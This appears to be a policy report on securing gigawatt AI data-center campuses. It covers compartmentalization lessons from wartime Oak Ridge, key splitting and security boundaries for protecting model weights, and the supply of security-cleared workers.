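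### Dividing knowledge in wartime Oak Ridge

The Army built Y-12 in 1943 as part of the Manhattan Project, the secret program to make an atomic bomb. About 22,000 people worked there at its peak in 1945. Many operated calutrons, machines that used large magnets to separate the rare kind of uranium needed for a bomb. The operators were often young women just out of Tennessee high schools, who watched meters and turned knobs to keep the readings in range. Their supervisors didn't tell them what the machines made, and most found out when the United States bombed Hiroshima.

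The operators did the job well without knowing its purpose. When managers compared their output with that of the scientists who had developed the machines, the operators' was higher. The scientists tended to investigate every odd reading, while the operators just corrected it. Tasks that can be done this way are fairly common in data centers too. For example, a technician can reseat a network card without knowing which model the machine is training.

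But dividing knowledge could also be dangerous. Emilio Segrè, a physicist from Los Alamos, visited Oak Ridge and found workers storing uranium in ways that might have started a nuclear chain reaction. They didn't know that it takes much less uranium to start one when the uranium is dissolved in water than when it is dry metal. Richard Feynman, also from Los Alamos, then went there and insisted on explaining the danger to the plant's engineers. Workers at an AI campus similarly need to know which valves, cables and alarms matter most, even though a saboteur could use the same knowledge to choose targets.

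The method also fails with people whose jobs take them across the divisions. George Koval, an American-born agent of Soviet military intelligence, was a soldier who measured radiation at Oak Ridge, which took him through many parts of the complex that other workers never saw. He left for the Soviet Union in 1948, before investigators had identified him. At the example campus, the equivalent might be a technician who repairs network switches in all eight buildings, or an engineer who reads the monitoring data from every hall. The owner should vet such people more thoroughly than colleagues with the same skills who work in a single building.

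The Army kept workers from knowing the purpose of their work, but it also fenced the site and investigated them. Managers could divide the secret into pieces because most people had never heard of an atomic bomb. Everyone who works at an AI campus knows what it is for, so an owner gains less from hiding the purpose of the work than from making sure that no one person can do everything needed to steal a model.

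Encryption makes this possible. Suppose the owner stores the weights in encrypted form and divides the key among five custodians, any three of whom can restore it. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each custodian knows one other point on the curve. For a threshold of three, the curve is a quadratic:

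y = key + ax + bx²

The numbers a and b are random, and nobody keeps them. Three points determine the curve and therefore the key. Two dishonest custodians learn nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a curve that fits their two points. In practice the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number, which makes this exactly true. A thief who took a drive would then have only unreadable data, even if he knew what was on it.

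This protects weights in storage. It doesn't protect them once the custodians have combined the key and the machines have loaded the model.

### Three boundaries for the example campus

Suppose the owner of the example campus wants everyone inside the boundary to have a clearance, or the strictest private vetting if there is no classified work, and plans to escort everyone else. The boundary could enclose the whole site, the data halls, or only the rooms and machines that hold weights and keys. The table shows who would be inside each boundary after the first two buildings open.

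| Group | Whole site | Data halls | Only weights and keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction workers in the six unfinished buildings | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| Contractors who service chillers, generators and switchgear | Inside | Outside, except when they work on pipes or power units at the racks | Outside |
| Delivery drivers, office cleaners and gate guards | Inside | Outside | Outside |
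| Guards and cleaners who enter the halls | Inside | Inside | Outside, unless they enter the protected rooms |
| Server technicians, including the makers' | Inside | Inside | Inside if they open machines that can hold readable weights |
| Staff who manage the stored weights and the keys | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Engineers and researchers who log in from elsewhere | Depends on their access | Depends on their access | Depends on their access |

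The last row is the same in every column because a fence doesn't stop someone who works over a network. The owner needs a second boundary, in software, that limits what each account can read, copy or change. An engineer in another state who can export the weights belongs inside this boundary, but an engineer who can only see a temperature chart may not.

A boundary around **the whole site** is the easiest to explain and guard. It has one fence and one set of rules, and it covers the cooling plant as well as the computers. But once the first building receives protected data, the builders in the six unfinished buildings are inside the boundary too, and there is no hall where technicians can work while they wait for clearances. This option makes more sense for a finished campus with no plans to expand, though even there it would cover people who never go near the computers.

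The requirement for cleared workers can start on a different date in each data hall. In the third building, uncleared crews could do nearly all the work up to and including rack testing, provided that the test programs contain nothing secret. Inspectors would then check the hall and lock it before the owner loads any model weights.

Before construction starts, the owner has to plan how to keep the halls separate. If two halls share a corridor, a cable room or a cooling loop, opening the first puts part of the second inside the boundary. Separate entrances and shut-off valves outside the walls keep the crews apart. They also help if the owner later empties one hall for a refit.

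The boundary's starting date is hard to keep to when a customer wants to begin early, as OpenAI did at Abilene, because each week of computing is worth a great deal of money. An owner could let early customers run less valuable models in the hall until inspectors finish. The owner would then earn some income without putting the boundary into effect before the builders have left.

The smallest boundary would enclose only the rooms and machines that hold weights and keys, but even that may be a large area. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. A current rack of 72 accelerators has more than 13 terabytes of fast memory, enough for several copies of the model. If the campus runs the same model everywhere, nearly all of its 5,600 racks hold some or all of the weights, so the boundary would enclose almost all of the data halls.

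One way for the owner to keep the protected area small is to run the most valuable models in only one building, perhaps one like the sealed inference center RAND proposed, and use the other buildings for less sensitive work. This is straightforward for a company that mainly uses its models to answer customers' questions, but it doesn't suit a training job spread over the whole campus.

The owner could also use confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside protected parts of the chips. In principle, a technician could then replace a cable or a power supply without being able to read the data passing through the machine. But the protection is weakest against someone with physical access. In October 2025, university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory. They used it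 to extract the keys that processors use to prove they are running in protected mode, which also undermined a similar protection on Nvidia's accelerators. Chip makers generally don't promise to stop such attacks.

A server technician is one of the few people who could install such a device, so it would be unwise, at least with current chips, to rely on encryption and leave technicians outside the boundary. For most campuses, the best choice is probably a boundary around each live data hall, with a smaller one inside it around the stored weights and keys. The people who restore keys or approve exports would need the strictest vetting, and a technician could work in the hall without entering the smaller area.

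### What people outside the boundary can still do

A reasonable objection to a small boundary is that uncleared workers can still compromise the hall. A device that one of them hides in a wall before the hall opens will be inside the boundary afterward. A contractor who services the chillers can shut the hall down without entering it.

Y-12 provides some evidence for this concern. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Access Controls at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2005), 16 foreign construction workers used fake green cards to get into Y-12 facilities. Some received badges for the main site. Others worked on an adjacent leased building that would later hold documents up to the Secret level. The request for bids had required workers there to be citizens, but the signed contract omitted that requirement, and officials relied on a subcontractor to certify its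 own employees. Counterintelligence staff learned about the workers from the inspectors.

The inspectors found sensitive documents lying unprotected in a construction trailer that the workers used, although in theory the builders had nothing secret to see because the leased building was unfinished. NNSA replied that there was no evidence that any of them had seen the documents. The inspectors didn't accuse the workers of spying, who may only have wanted construction jobs, but a spy could have used the same fake papers to enter the site.

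The project's managers don't seem to have worried much more afterward. SecurityInfoWatch's *Hiring for Construction at Oak Ridge Nuclear Facility Raises Security Issues* reports that the project team wanted permission to hire legally qualified foreign workers so that more subcontractors could take part. The site was outside the high-security zone, and a federal spokesman said that security was "really just not a concern" there. That was reasonable for a publicly accessible office building, but it would be a poor attitude toward an unfinished data hall, which will later be inside the boundary.

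Officials could have prevented these failures without clearing the builders, by putting the clause in the contract, checking documents with the immigration authorities and locking the trailer. An owner who requires clearances only after the builders have left has to do the basic checks properly, because the builders won't go through the more thorough ones.

Inspection can catch some of what those checks miss, but its value depends on how many things an attacker has to tamper with. If inspectors open a random quarter of the hall's electrical panels and would recognize a device if they saw one, they have a 25% chance of finding a single device. If the attacker needs devices in ten panels, the inspectors have a 94% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.75¹⁰). Random inspection therefore suits the thousands of ordinary panels and cable trays, but the few places where one device could do great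 harm, such as the network connection that leaves the hall, need a complete inspection just before the hall opens.

Inspectors can't be sure of finding every hidden device, as the Americans learned at their embassy in Moscow. But to steal weights, a device has to reach the data and then send out a very large file. Owners can make both steps harder by encrypting the links between machines, shielding the hall against radio signals, and limiting how much data may leave. A microphone in the ceiling could still record technicians talking, so they shouldn't discuss passwords or security plans in the hall.

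Design matters even more for outages, because no boundary could enclose everything a campus depends on. Its power may arrive over many miles of transmission lines, and its gas through a pipeline that another company owns. Clearing the chiller contractor doesn't protect either supply, and it doesn't prevent honest mistakes. In 2013 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the NSA's Utah center had suffered ten electrical failures in 13 months, which destroyed equipment and delayed its opening by about a year. Officials and contractors argued over the design and installation of the electrical system, not over sabotage.

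Designing for failures of this kind also limits what a saboteur can do. If each building of the example campus has its own cooling loop and power feeds, one act of sabotage in the plant stops about an eighth of the accelerators. A training job that uses all eight buildings would still stop, but engineers can restart it on the remaining machines from its last saved copy. Temperature sensors inside the hall, on a separate system from the cooling controls, let operators shut the computers down safely even if someone has tampered with the plant's readings.

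A large transformer can take two years or more to replace, so the owner needs a spare or an alternative supply. A single engineer may be able to change the settings of every chiller or circuit breaker on the campus at once. Engineers with this access work outside the data halls, but the owner should vet them as strictly as those inside and require a second person to approve their changes. There are probably few of them, so the owner could do this without clearing everyone else who services the plant.

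## Whether enough cleared labor exists for gigawatt AI campuses

With a boundary around each live data hall, the example campus would need a few hundred people with clearances. With a boundary around the whole site, it would need more than 5,000. People who doubt that the United States can supply them reason roughly as follows:

1. A gigawatt campus needs thousands of builders and hundreds of operators.
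2. Most of them would need clearances.
3. Few people who already have clearances know the right trade, live near the site and are free to move.
4. The government can't clear new people fast enough.
5. Escorts and smaller boundaries can't make up the difference.

If all five claims are true, cleared labor will limit how many secure campuses the country can build. If any one is false, an owner has a way around the shortage, though it may be slow or expensive.

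### Electricians are scarce even without clearances

Plenty of evidence suggests that builders are hard to find. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade association, estimated that construction would have to attract 349,000 net new workers in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, reports a shortage of about 439,000 workers in November 2025, most of them skilled. That looks like the same association's estimate for the previous year, so the two figures probably aren't independent. Both seem to be forecasts of how many people the industry needs to attract, not counts of unfilled jobs.

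The shortage matters most in electrical work, which makes up 45% to 70% of the cost of building a data center, according to the electricians' union, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW). Ben Burgett, who oversees a gigawatt of data center projects at Gray Construction, told the property news site Bisnow that on every project "it's all about electricians". The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 81,000 job openings for electricians a year, most of them from electricians who retire or change occupation. Bisnow reports that the bureau predicts a yearly shortage of that size, but this is probably a misreading, because employers fill many of those openings.

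The shortage is also uneven across the country, which national totals don't show. IBEW's *The DATA CENTER Surge* reports that Meta expects 5,000 construction jobs at a campus in northeastern Louisiana, where the local electricians' union has 500 members and nearly all who want work already have it. Many of the workers will therefore have to come from elsewhere. A homebuilder in Abilene told The Texas Tribune (2026) that houses took two months longer to finish than before the data centers came.

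Operators need far fewer people, but they have trouble hiring too. The Uptime Institute, an advisory firm, has found for several years that around half of the data center operators it surveys struggle to find qualified staff. A company can train a server technician in months, but an electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years. That is several times longer than the wait for a Top Secret clearance, so it is harder to supply trained electricians than to clear them.

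### Who would need a clearance

It is much less certain that most of these people would need clearances. Only a company with classified work can get clearances for its staff, so the size of the cleared workforce matters only if a campus takes on such work or Congress creates a new kind of clearance for AI sites.

Even at those campuses, builders need clearances or escorts only if a customer insists or if they work where classified data is already present. Owners can usually avoid having builders work around classified data, though they may lose months of computing time by doing so.

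### How many cleared people there are

The latest public count by level appears to be ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020). It gives the number of people eligible for classified information on October 1, 2019:

| | Confidential or Secret | Top Secret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government employees and military | 2,185,768 | 711,404 | 2,897,172 |
| Contractors | 533,009 | 497,271 | 1,030,280 |
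| Other, mostly people whose employer type was not recorded | 141,100 | 175,385 | 316,485 |
| Total | 2,859,877 | 1,384,060 | 4,243,937 |

More than two-thirds of these people were soldiers, sailors and civil servants, whom a data center can't hire until they leave those jobs. Nearly all the contractors were using their clearances, and only about 85,000 were eligible but had no current access to classified information. Fewer than 25,000 of those were at the Top Secret level. On those figures, an owner who wanted cleared contractors would have had to take most of them from other employers.

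The reserve appears much larger in more recent figures. Using Defense Department data, ClearanceJobs reported that about 5.5 million people were eligible for access to classified information in early fiscal year 2026. Between 2.2 and 2.4 million of them had access, which leaves more than three million who did not. ClearanceJobs writer Lindy Kyzer calls this one of the largest untapped pools of talent in national security and thinks employers often struggle to hire because people and jobs aren't being matched. She proposes a "Clearance Ready Reserve" to keep track of cleared people after they leave.

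The three million figure may overstate how many workers a campus could hire. The Performance Accountability Council, which publishes the data, notes that the count includes people who have left but whose eligibility hasn't expired. It also attributes recent growth to a surge in military and federal law enforcement hiring. New recruits who are eligible but haven't yet needed access aren't looking for data center jobs. People who have been out of cleared work for more than two years have traditionally needed a new investigation, so those who have left are useful to an employer for only a limited time.

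None of these sources breaks the total down by occupation, so nobody outside the government seems to know how many cleared electricians there are. Just under a million contractor employees are enrolled in continuous vetting, or about 0.6% of the US labor force of about 170 million. As a crude estimate, if electricians were as likely as anyone else to be among them, about 4,700 of the country's roughly 820,000 electricians would be enrolled.

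The true number of cleared electricians could easily be half the estimate or several times as large. Many cleared jobs are in offices, which would lower the number, but shipyards and military bases employ cleared electricians, which would raise it. If a third of the example campus's 5,000 builders are electricians, a fully cleared workforce would need about 1,700 cleared electricians. Ten campuses building at once would need 17,000, more than three times the estimate. The claim that few cleared people have the right trade is therefore probably true for electricians, even though the country has millions of people with clearances.

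Location reduces the supply further. Cleared workers are concentrated around Washington, military bases and large defense plants, while developers choose sites for cheap power and land. Some places have cleared workers as well as cheap power and land. Abilene is home to Dyess Air Force Base, and airmen who leave the service there may have clearances and useful technical training. But the base is preparing for an expanded mission, so it will compete with the campus for workers and housing.

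### What shipyards and a bomber show

Submarine yards employ many welders, pipefitters and electricians on ships whose details are secret. Newport News Shipbuilding in Virginia and Electric Boat in New England each have more than 20,000 employees. Electric Boat planned to hire 8,000 people in 2026, according to a local newspaper report summarized by the Office of Congressman Joe Courtney (*The Day*, 2026).

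These people may not all hold clearances, and neither yard seems to publish the share who do. In June 2026 a shipyard employer, apparently the parent company of Newport News, advertised for a deck electrician and wrote that citizenship "may be required for certain positions" (iHireConstruction, *Deck Electrician Experienced*, 2026). Only citizens can get a full clearance, so an employer that cleared every electrician would require citizenship for all of them. The wording could be standard text for all of the company's jobs, but it suggests that the yards also divide their work between people who need clearances and people who don't.

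The yards also show how turnover wastes clearances. A Navy office that supports submarine suppliers put yearly attrition at the major yards between 10% and 20%, and at 30% or more in some critical trades, according to *Young Submarine Workers Are Leaving for Less Demanding Jobs* (2026). If 30% of a crew leaves each year at a steady rate, about 17% will leave before an average Secret clearance arrives and about 21% before a Top Secret one. The actual loss would probably be higher, since the Navy office found that people are most likely to leave in their first year.

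The B-2 bomber is better evidence that manual workers can get clearances in large numbers. Northrop built it in California during the 1980s with more than 10,000 workers, many of them aircraft mechanics and assemblers, while the government kept nearly everything about the aircraft secret. The public record doesn't make clear how long each worker waited for a clearance, but Northrop had about seven years to build up the workforce between winning the contract in 1981 and showing the first aircraft to the public in 1988. The government also reimbursed the company's costs during development.

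The B-2 program is a reasonable model for staffing the campus's permanent technicians, whom the owner can hire gradually and keep, but a poor one for its builders. A B-2 mechanic could use the same clearance for years, whereas a concrete worker might spend six months on a data center, which is less time than it would take to get a clearance.

### Demand in three cases

The published staffing figures don't count outside contractors, so we assume that the example campus has 200 regular ones in addition to its 300 permanent staff. They include vendor technicians, guards and people who service the cooling and power equipment. Three policies then give very different totals:

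- **Everyone cleared.** All 5,000 builders, the 300 permanent staff and the 200 contractors need clearances, or 5,500 people.
- **Operators and technicians cleared, but not builders.** The campus needs 500. This is a little generous, since some of the contractors would never enter a data hall.
- **Only the staff of an inner area cleared.** Suppose the rooms that hold stored weights and keys have ten posts staffed around the clock, which takes 42 people, and another 18 people work there during the day. The campus needs 60.

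The last policy works only if the data halls process nothing classified. The owner would also have to rely on private screening for the technicians who open machines running the company's own model.

The next table compares these totals with the number of contractor employees in continuous vetting, about 984,000, and with two annual counts of DCSA decisions. In fiscal year 2025, DCSA completed about 722,800 adjudications of all kinds and about 91,200 interim determinations for contractors. DCSA routinely considers contractors' new applicants for interim clearances, so the interim count is more useful here. It roughly indicates how many new people from industry enter the system each year.

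| | Everyone | Operators and technicians | Inner area only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One campus | 5,500 | 500 | 60 |
| Ten campuses | 55,000 | 5,000 | 600 |
| Ten campuses, as a share of enrolled contractor employees | 5.6% | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| Ten campuses, as a share of a year's adjudications | 7.6% | 0.7% | 0.08% |
| Ten campuses, as a share of a year's interim determinations for contractors | 60% | 5.5% | 0.7% |

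Clearing everyone at ten campuses in the same year would increase the usual annual number of new clearance applicants from industry by well over half. The increase would be less than 2% in each year if the campuses cleared only operators and technicians and hired them over three years.

According to ODNI, agencies approved 964,138 clearances in 2019, including about 280,000 for contractors. That total overstates how many new people the government could clear, because some of the databases couldn't separate first clearances from renewals.

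### What changes the answer most

All of these inputs are uncertain, so the table below starts from the 5,000 operators and technicians at ten campuses and changes one assumption at a time, except where noted.

| Assumption | Clearances needed for ten campuses |
|---|---|
| Operators and technicians only | 5,000 |
| Builders as well | 55,000 |
| Builders as well, with two people passing through each construction job | 105,000 |
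| Builders as well, with staggered construction and shared crews | 25,000 |
| Inner area only | 600 |
| 100 permanent staff at each campus instead of 300 | 3,000 |
| 900 permanent staff at each campus | 11,000 |
| Ten separate companies, each clearing 1,000 researchers and engineers who log in | 15,000 |
| 15% yearly turnover over five years | 8,750 |

The total depends by far the most on whether builders need clearances. Requiring them multiplies it by 11, while the uncertainty about permanent staff changes it by roughly a factor of two either way. The number of builders is also highly uncertain. Chmura, a labor market research firm, assumes that a typical large data center needs 750 builders at its peak but 300 on average. At the same ratio, the example campus would average 2,000 builders. Ten campuses that built at different times and shared cleared crews might then need 20,000 builders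 instead of 50,000, much as nuclear plants share workers who travel from one shutdown to the next. But turnover as high as in some shipyard trades could erase the savings.

Researchers who log in to classified systems also need clearances, even if they never enter the data halls. A company can use the same researchers for all of its campuses, so the number needed depends more on how many companies do classified work than on how many campuses there are.

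Escorts alone wouldn't solve the problem during construction. At three workers to an escort, 5,000 builders on one shift need about 1,670 cleared escorts, and ten campuses need nearly 17,000. With a smaller secure boundary, nearly all the builders would need neither clearances nor escorts. Escorts are more practical once the halls are running. In the earlier example, 60 uncleared workers needed 84 escorts on the payroll. Ten such campuses would need 840, whom the owners could find or clear over a couple of years. Escorts and boundaries can therefore fill the gap at a campus that separates its live halls from its construction sites, but they may not at a campus that doesn't.

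### Whether the government could clear them in time

The government can clear several thousand more people a year, but it has trouble with sudden increases. Czyz testified that DCSA conducts around two million investigations a year, and the agency reported more than 2.6 million for fiscal year 2025. Most of these are for jobs that need less vetting than Top Secret work, so the totals don't show how many more Top Secret investigations the agency could do.

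In mid-2026 DCSA had about 152,000 open investigations. A Performance Accountability Council report for the same quarter gives 121,000 and doesn't explain the difference. GAO found that clearance figures are often this inconsistent. Adding 55,000 cases would increase the backlog by 36% or 45%, depending on which figure is right, and adding 5,000 would increase it by about 3% or 4%.

DCSA's recent experience suggests that a surge of applicants would delay clearances even if the agency had enough investigators. When DCSA worked through its old investigations in 2025, many finished cases reached adjudicators at once. By March 2026, the adjudicators had a backlog of about 3,000 Top Secret and 9,000 Secret cases, according to Information Security Oversight Office minutes. If working through old investigations could create that backlog, 55,000 extra applicants would probably lengthen the wait for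 everyone.

Perry Russell-Hunter, who runs the office that hears contractors' appeals, told the same meeting that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favorably. The rate might be somewhat lower for tradespeople hired from the open market, because the 98% includes people who had already passed once and presumably excludes those who withdrew or never applied. An electrician who uses marijuana where state law allows it, for example, may decide not to apply.

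An eight-month wait is inconvenient for permanent staff, but it fits into the construction schedule. They don't need clearances until the hall receives classified data, so an owner with a signed contract can start their applications during construction. Builders have no comparable time to wait before their work begins. At Abilene, the first AI workloads ran about a year after construction started, so an electrician who applied for a Secret clearance on the first day would have spent more than half of that time waiting.

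Approval for SCI adds to the wait, but the government may be able to shorten this stage. A Defense Department representative said at the March meeting that an Air Force pilot program had cut processing times for SCI briefings by 60% to 80%. He estimated that it saved about $100 million a year in work that contractors could not otherwise have billed for, and he promised to argue for expanding it to the other services. Contractors at the meeting complained that the broader problem had gone unsolved for more than a year.

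### Borrowing another company's cleared workforce

A cloud company that wants classified work can rely on a contractor for some of the cleared staff. On July 30, 2026, CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to several of the largest AI laboratories, announced a collaboration with the defense contractor Leidos. CoreWeave would install its AI platform in accredited SCIFs for intelligence and defense agencies. Leidos would handle accreditation, secure design and cyber operations, and would tailor the system to each agency, according to The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026).

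Leidos has more than 50,000 employees and long experience with cleared work, so CoreWeave would not have to build the same organization from scratch. The Next Web concludes that the constraint on the business is clearance, not chips, but it uses "clearance" to mean both accredited space and cleared staff. The deal therefore isn't clean evidence of a labor shortage, since an agency might have the staff but lack a suitable room.

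It is also too early to call the collaboration a success. In July the companies had not signed definitive agreements, and CoreWeave said deployment would depend on agencies' needs and money from Congress. The Next Web expects the classified part to be tiny compared with CoreWeave's commercial capacity, which passed one gigawatt early in 2026. Neither company seems to have disclosed how many cleared workers the project would need or who would replace failed accelerators. If Leidos moved its technicians onto the project, it would have to replace them elsewhere, so the partnership would move cleared workers around without adding more.

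Sharing facilities can still reduce the total number of cleared workers needed. Congress has set up a pilot program that lets small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a provider's systems without building their own facilities. If 20 small companies use one accredited data center, they need one team of cleared technicians instead of 20. A gigawatt campus could reduce staffing in the same way on a larger scale, if the agencies that own the data were willing to share the campus.

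### Why some expect labor to be the limit

The pessimists' best argument starts from the shortage of ordinary electricians. PwC's *The real risk to the AI economy* argues that investors wrongly assume there are enough workers for the projects they are financing, and that the shortage is getting worse each quarter. PwC sells advice to companies in this position, but the reports from Louisiana and Abilene support its claim. If a commercial campus can't find 1,700 electricians, a secure campus that will take only some of them must have more trouble hiring.

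Even the ordinary rule for building a SCIF, which requires workers to be US persons, excludes some of the workforce. About a quarter of American construction workers were born abroad, and those on temporary visas or without legal status don't qualify. Requiring a clearance also excludes permanent residents and people who can't or won't explain their debts, drug use or foreign relatives to an investigator. Electricians who meet every condition can still decline to apply. Data center construction already pays up to 30% more than other construction, according to ITIF, so they can start a well-paid commercial job right away without filling out the security questionnaire.

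The pessimists can also point out that owners have strong reasons to let builders and outside specialists into live halls, often at short notice. An owner who needs 50 cleared pipefitters next week can't wait eight months, the average time for a clearance. Upgrades to older SCIFs could also need many of the same workers.

### Why others think it is manageable

Optimists reply that most of this shortage has nothing to do with clearances. A secure campus can hire nearly the same builders as a commercial one if the owner keeps classified data out until the builders leave, so a national shortage of electricians would delay both. The additional clearance requirement applies mainly to a few hundred permanent jobs.

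Those jobs cost little compared with the campus. If the owner paid all 500 operators and technicians an extra $50,000 a year for being cleared, the total would be $25 million a year, while a gigawatt campus with its chips costs tens of billions of dollars. The $50,000 is an assumption, since nobody seems to publish a reliable pay premium for cleared trades, but it is generous for most technicians. An owner could afford to double the premium, keep a third more technicians than it needs and train them on unclassified machines while they wait for clearances.

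The cleared population has also changed by far more than ten campuses would require. FAS's *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* (2016) reports that it fell from 5.1 million in 2013 to about 4.25 million in 2015. It grew by about 169,000 in the year before October 2019, and even the most demanding case, 55,000 people, is about a third of that increase. These changes show that the total is partly a policy choice, but they are weak evidence of how quickly an agency could produce cleared electricians, because they mostly involved soldiers and office workers.

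The optimists are probably right about a campus that clears only its operators and technicians, even if ten companies each build one. The supply of cleared electricians, crudely estimated at 4,700, is a reason for some care. If a fifth of the 5,000 operators and technicians at ten campuses had to be electricians, the campuses would need 1,000, or about a fifth of that supply. The owners would have to get clearances for most of them instead of hiring them from other cleared employers. They could do this if they started a year ahead.

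The pessimists are probably right that there is too little cleared labor for campuses whose builders must hold clearances. Ten such campuses might need more cleared electricians than exist, and the government would have to investigate tens of thousands of people for jobs that many would hold for a few months. One campus might find enough workers by paying very high wages and building slowly.

### The effect on other defense employers

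An owner who hires people with clearances avoids the eight-month wait but passes it on to another employer. The shipyard or contractor that loses a technician must either sponsor a replacement or hire a cleared one from a third employer, which then has the same problem. This continues until an employer hires an idle cleared person or clears a new one. DCSA therefore gets nearly as many new cases as if the campus had sponsored its own staff, and the delay falls on whichever employer has the least money to compete for workers.

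That employer may well be a shipyard. The Navy estimates that submarine construction will need 250,000 skilled workers over a decade, and the office that tracks attrition says young welders, pipefitters and electricians are leaving for data centers, among other places. The office attributes this to hard physical work and rigid schedules. According to Fortune (2025), Navy Secretary John Phelan has put more weight on pay, complaining that people can earn about as much at Buc-ee's, an air-conditioned chain of roadside stores, as they can by welding ships.

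Shipyards have raised wages, and Ingalls Shipbuilding in Mississippi recently gave the largest pay raise in its history (Fortune, 2026). But shipyards can't match an AI company's pay for long. Giving 20,000 yard workers an extra $50,000 each would cost $1 billion a year, 40 times the cost of the same raise for the campus's 500 workers. The yards also can't move to places with more workers, since they need deep water and their existing equipment.

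A few hundred departures would be easy to miss in the national totals. If a campus near Newport News hired 250 people from the shipyard there, the yard would lose about 1% of its workforce, on top of attrition that is already 10% to 20%. If all 250 were experienced nuclear electricians, however, its output could fall by far more than 1%, because other trades can't finish a compartment until the wiring is in. Replacing them would take years of training as well as new clearances.

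The government could reduce this damage through its contracts with AI companies. It might require an owner to sponsor a share of new applicants for clearances instead of hiring only people already cleared, or to pay for apprenticeships near the site. It could also steer secure campuses away from towns that depend on one shipyard or weapons plant. These conditions would slow the first campus somewhat, and an agency in a hurry for computing capacity might not insist on them.
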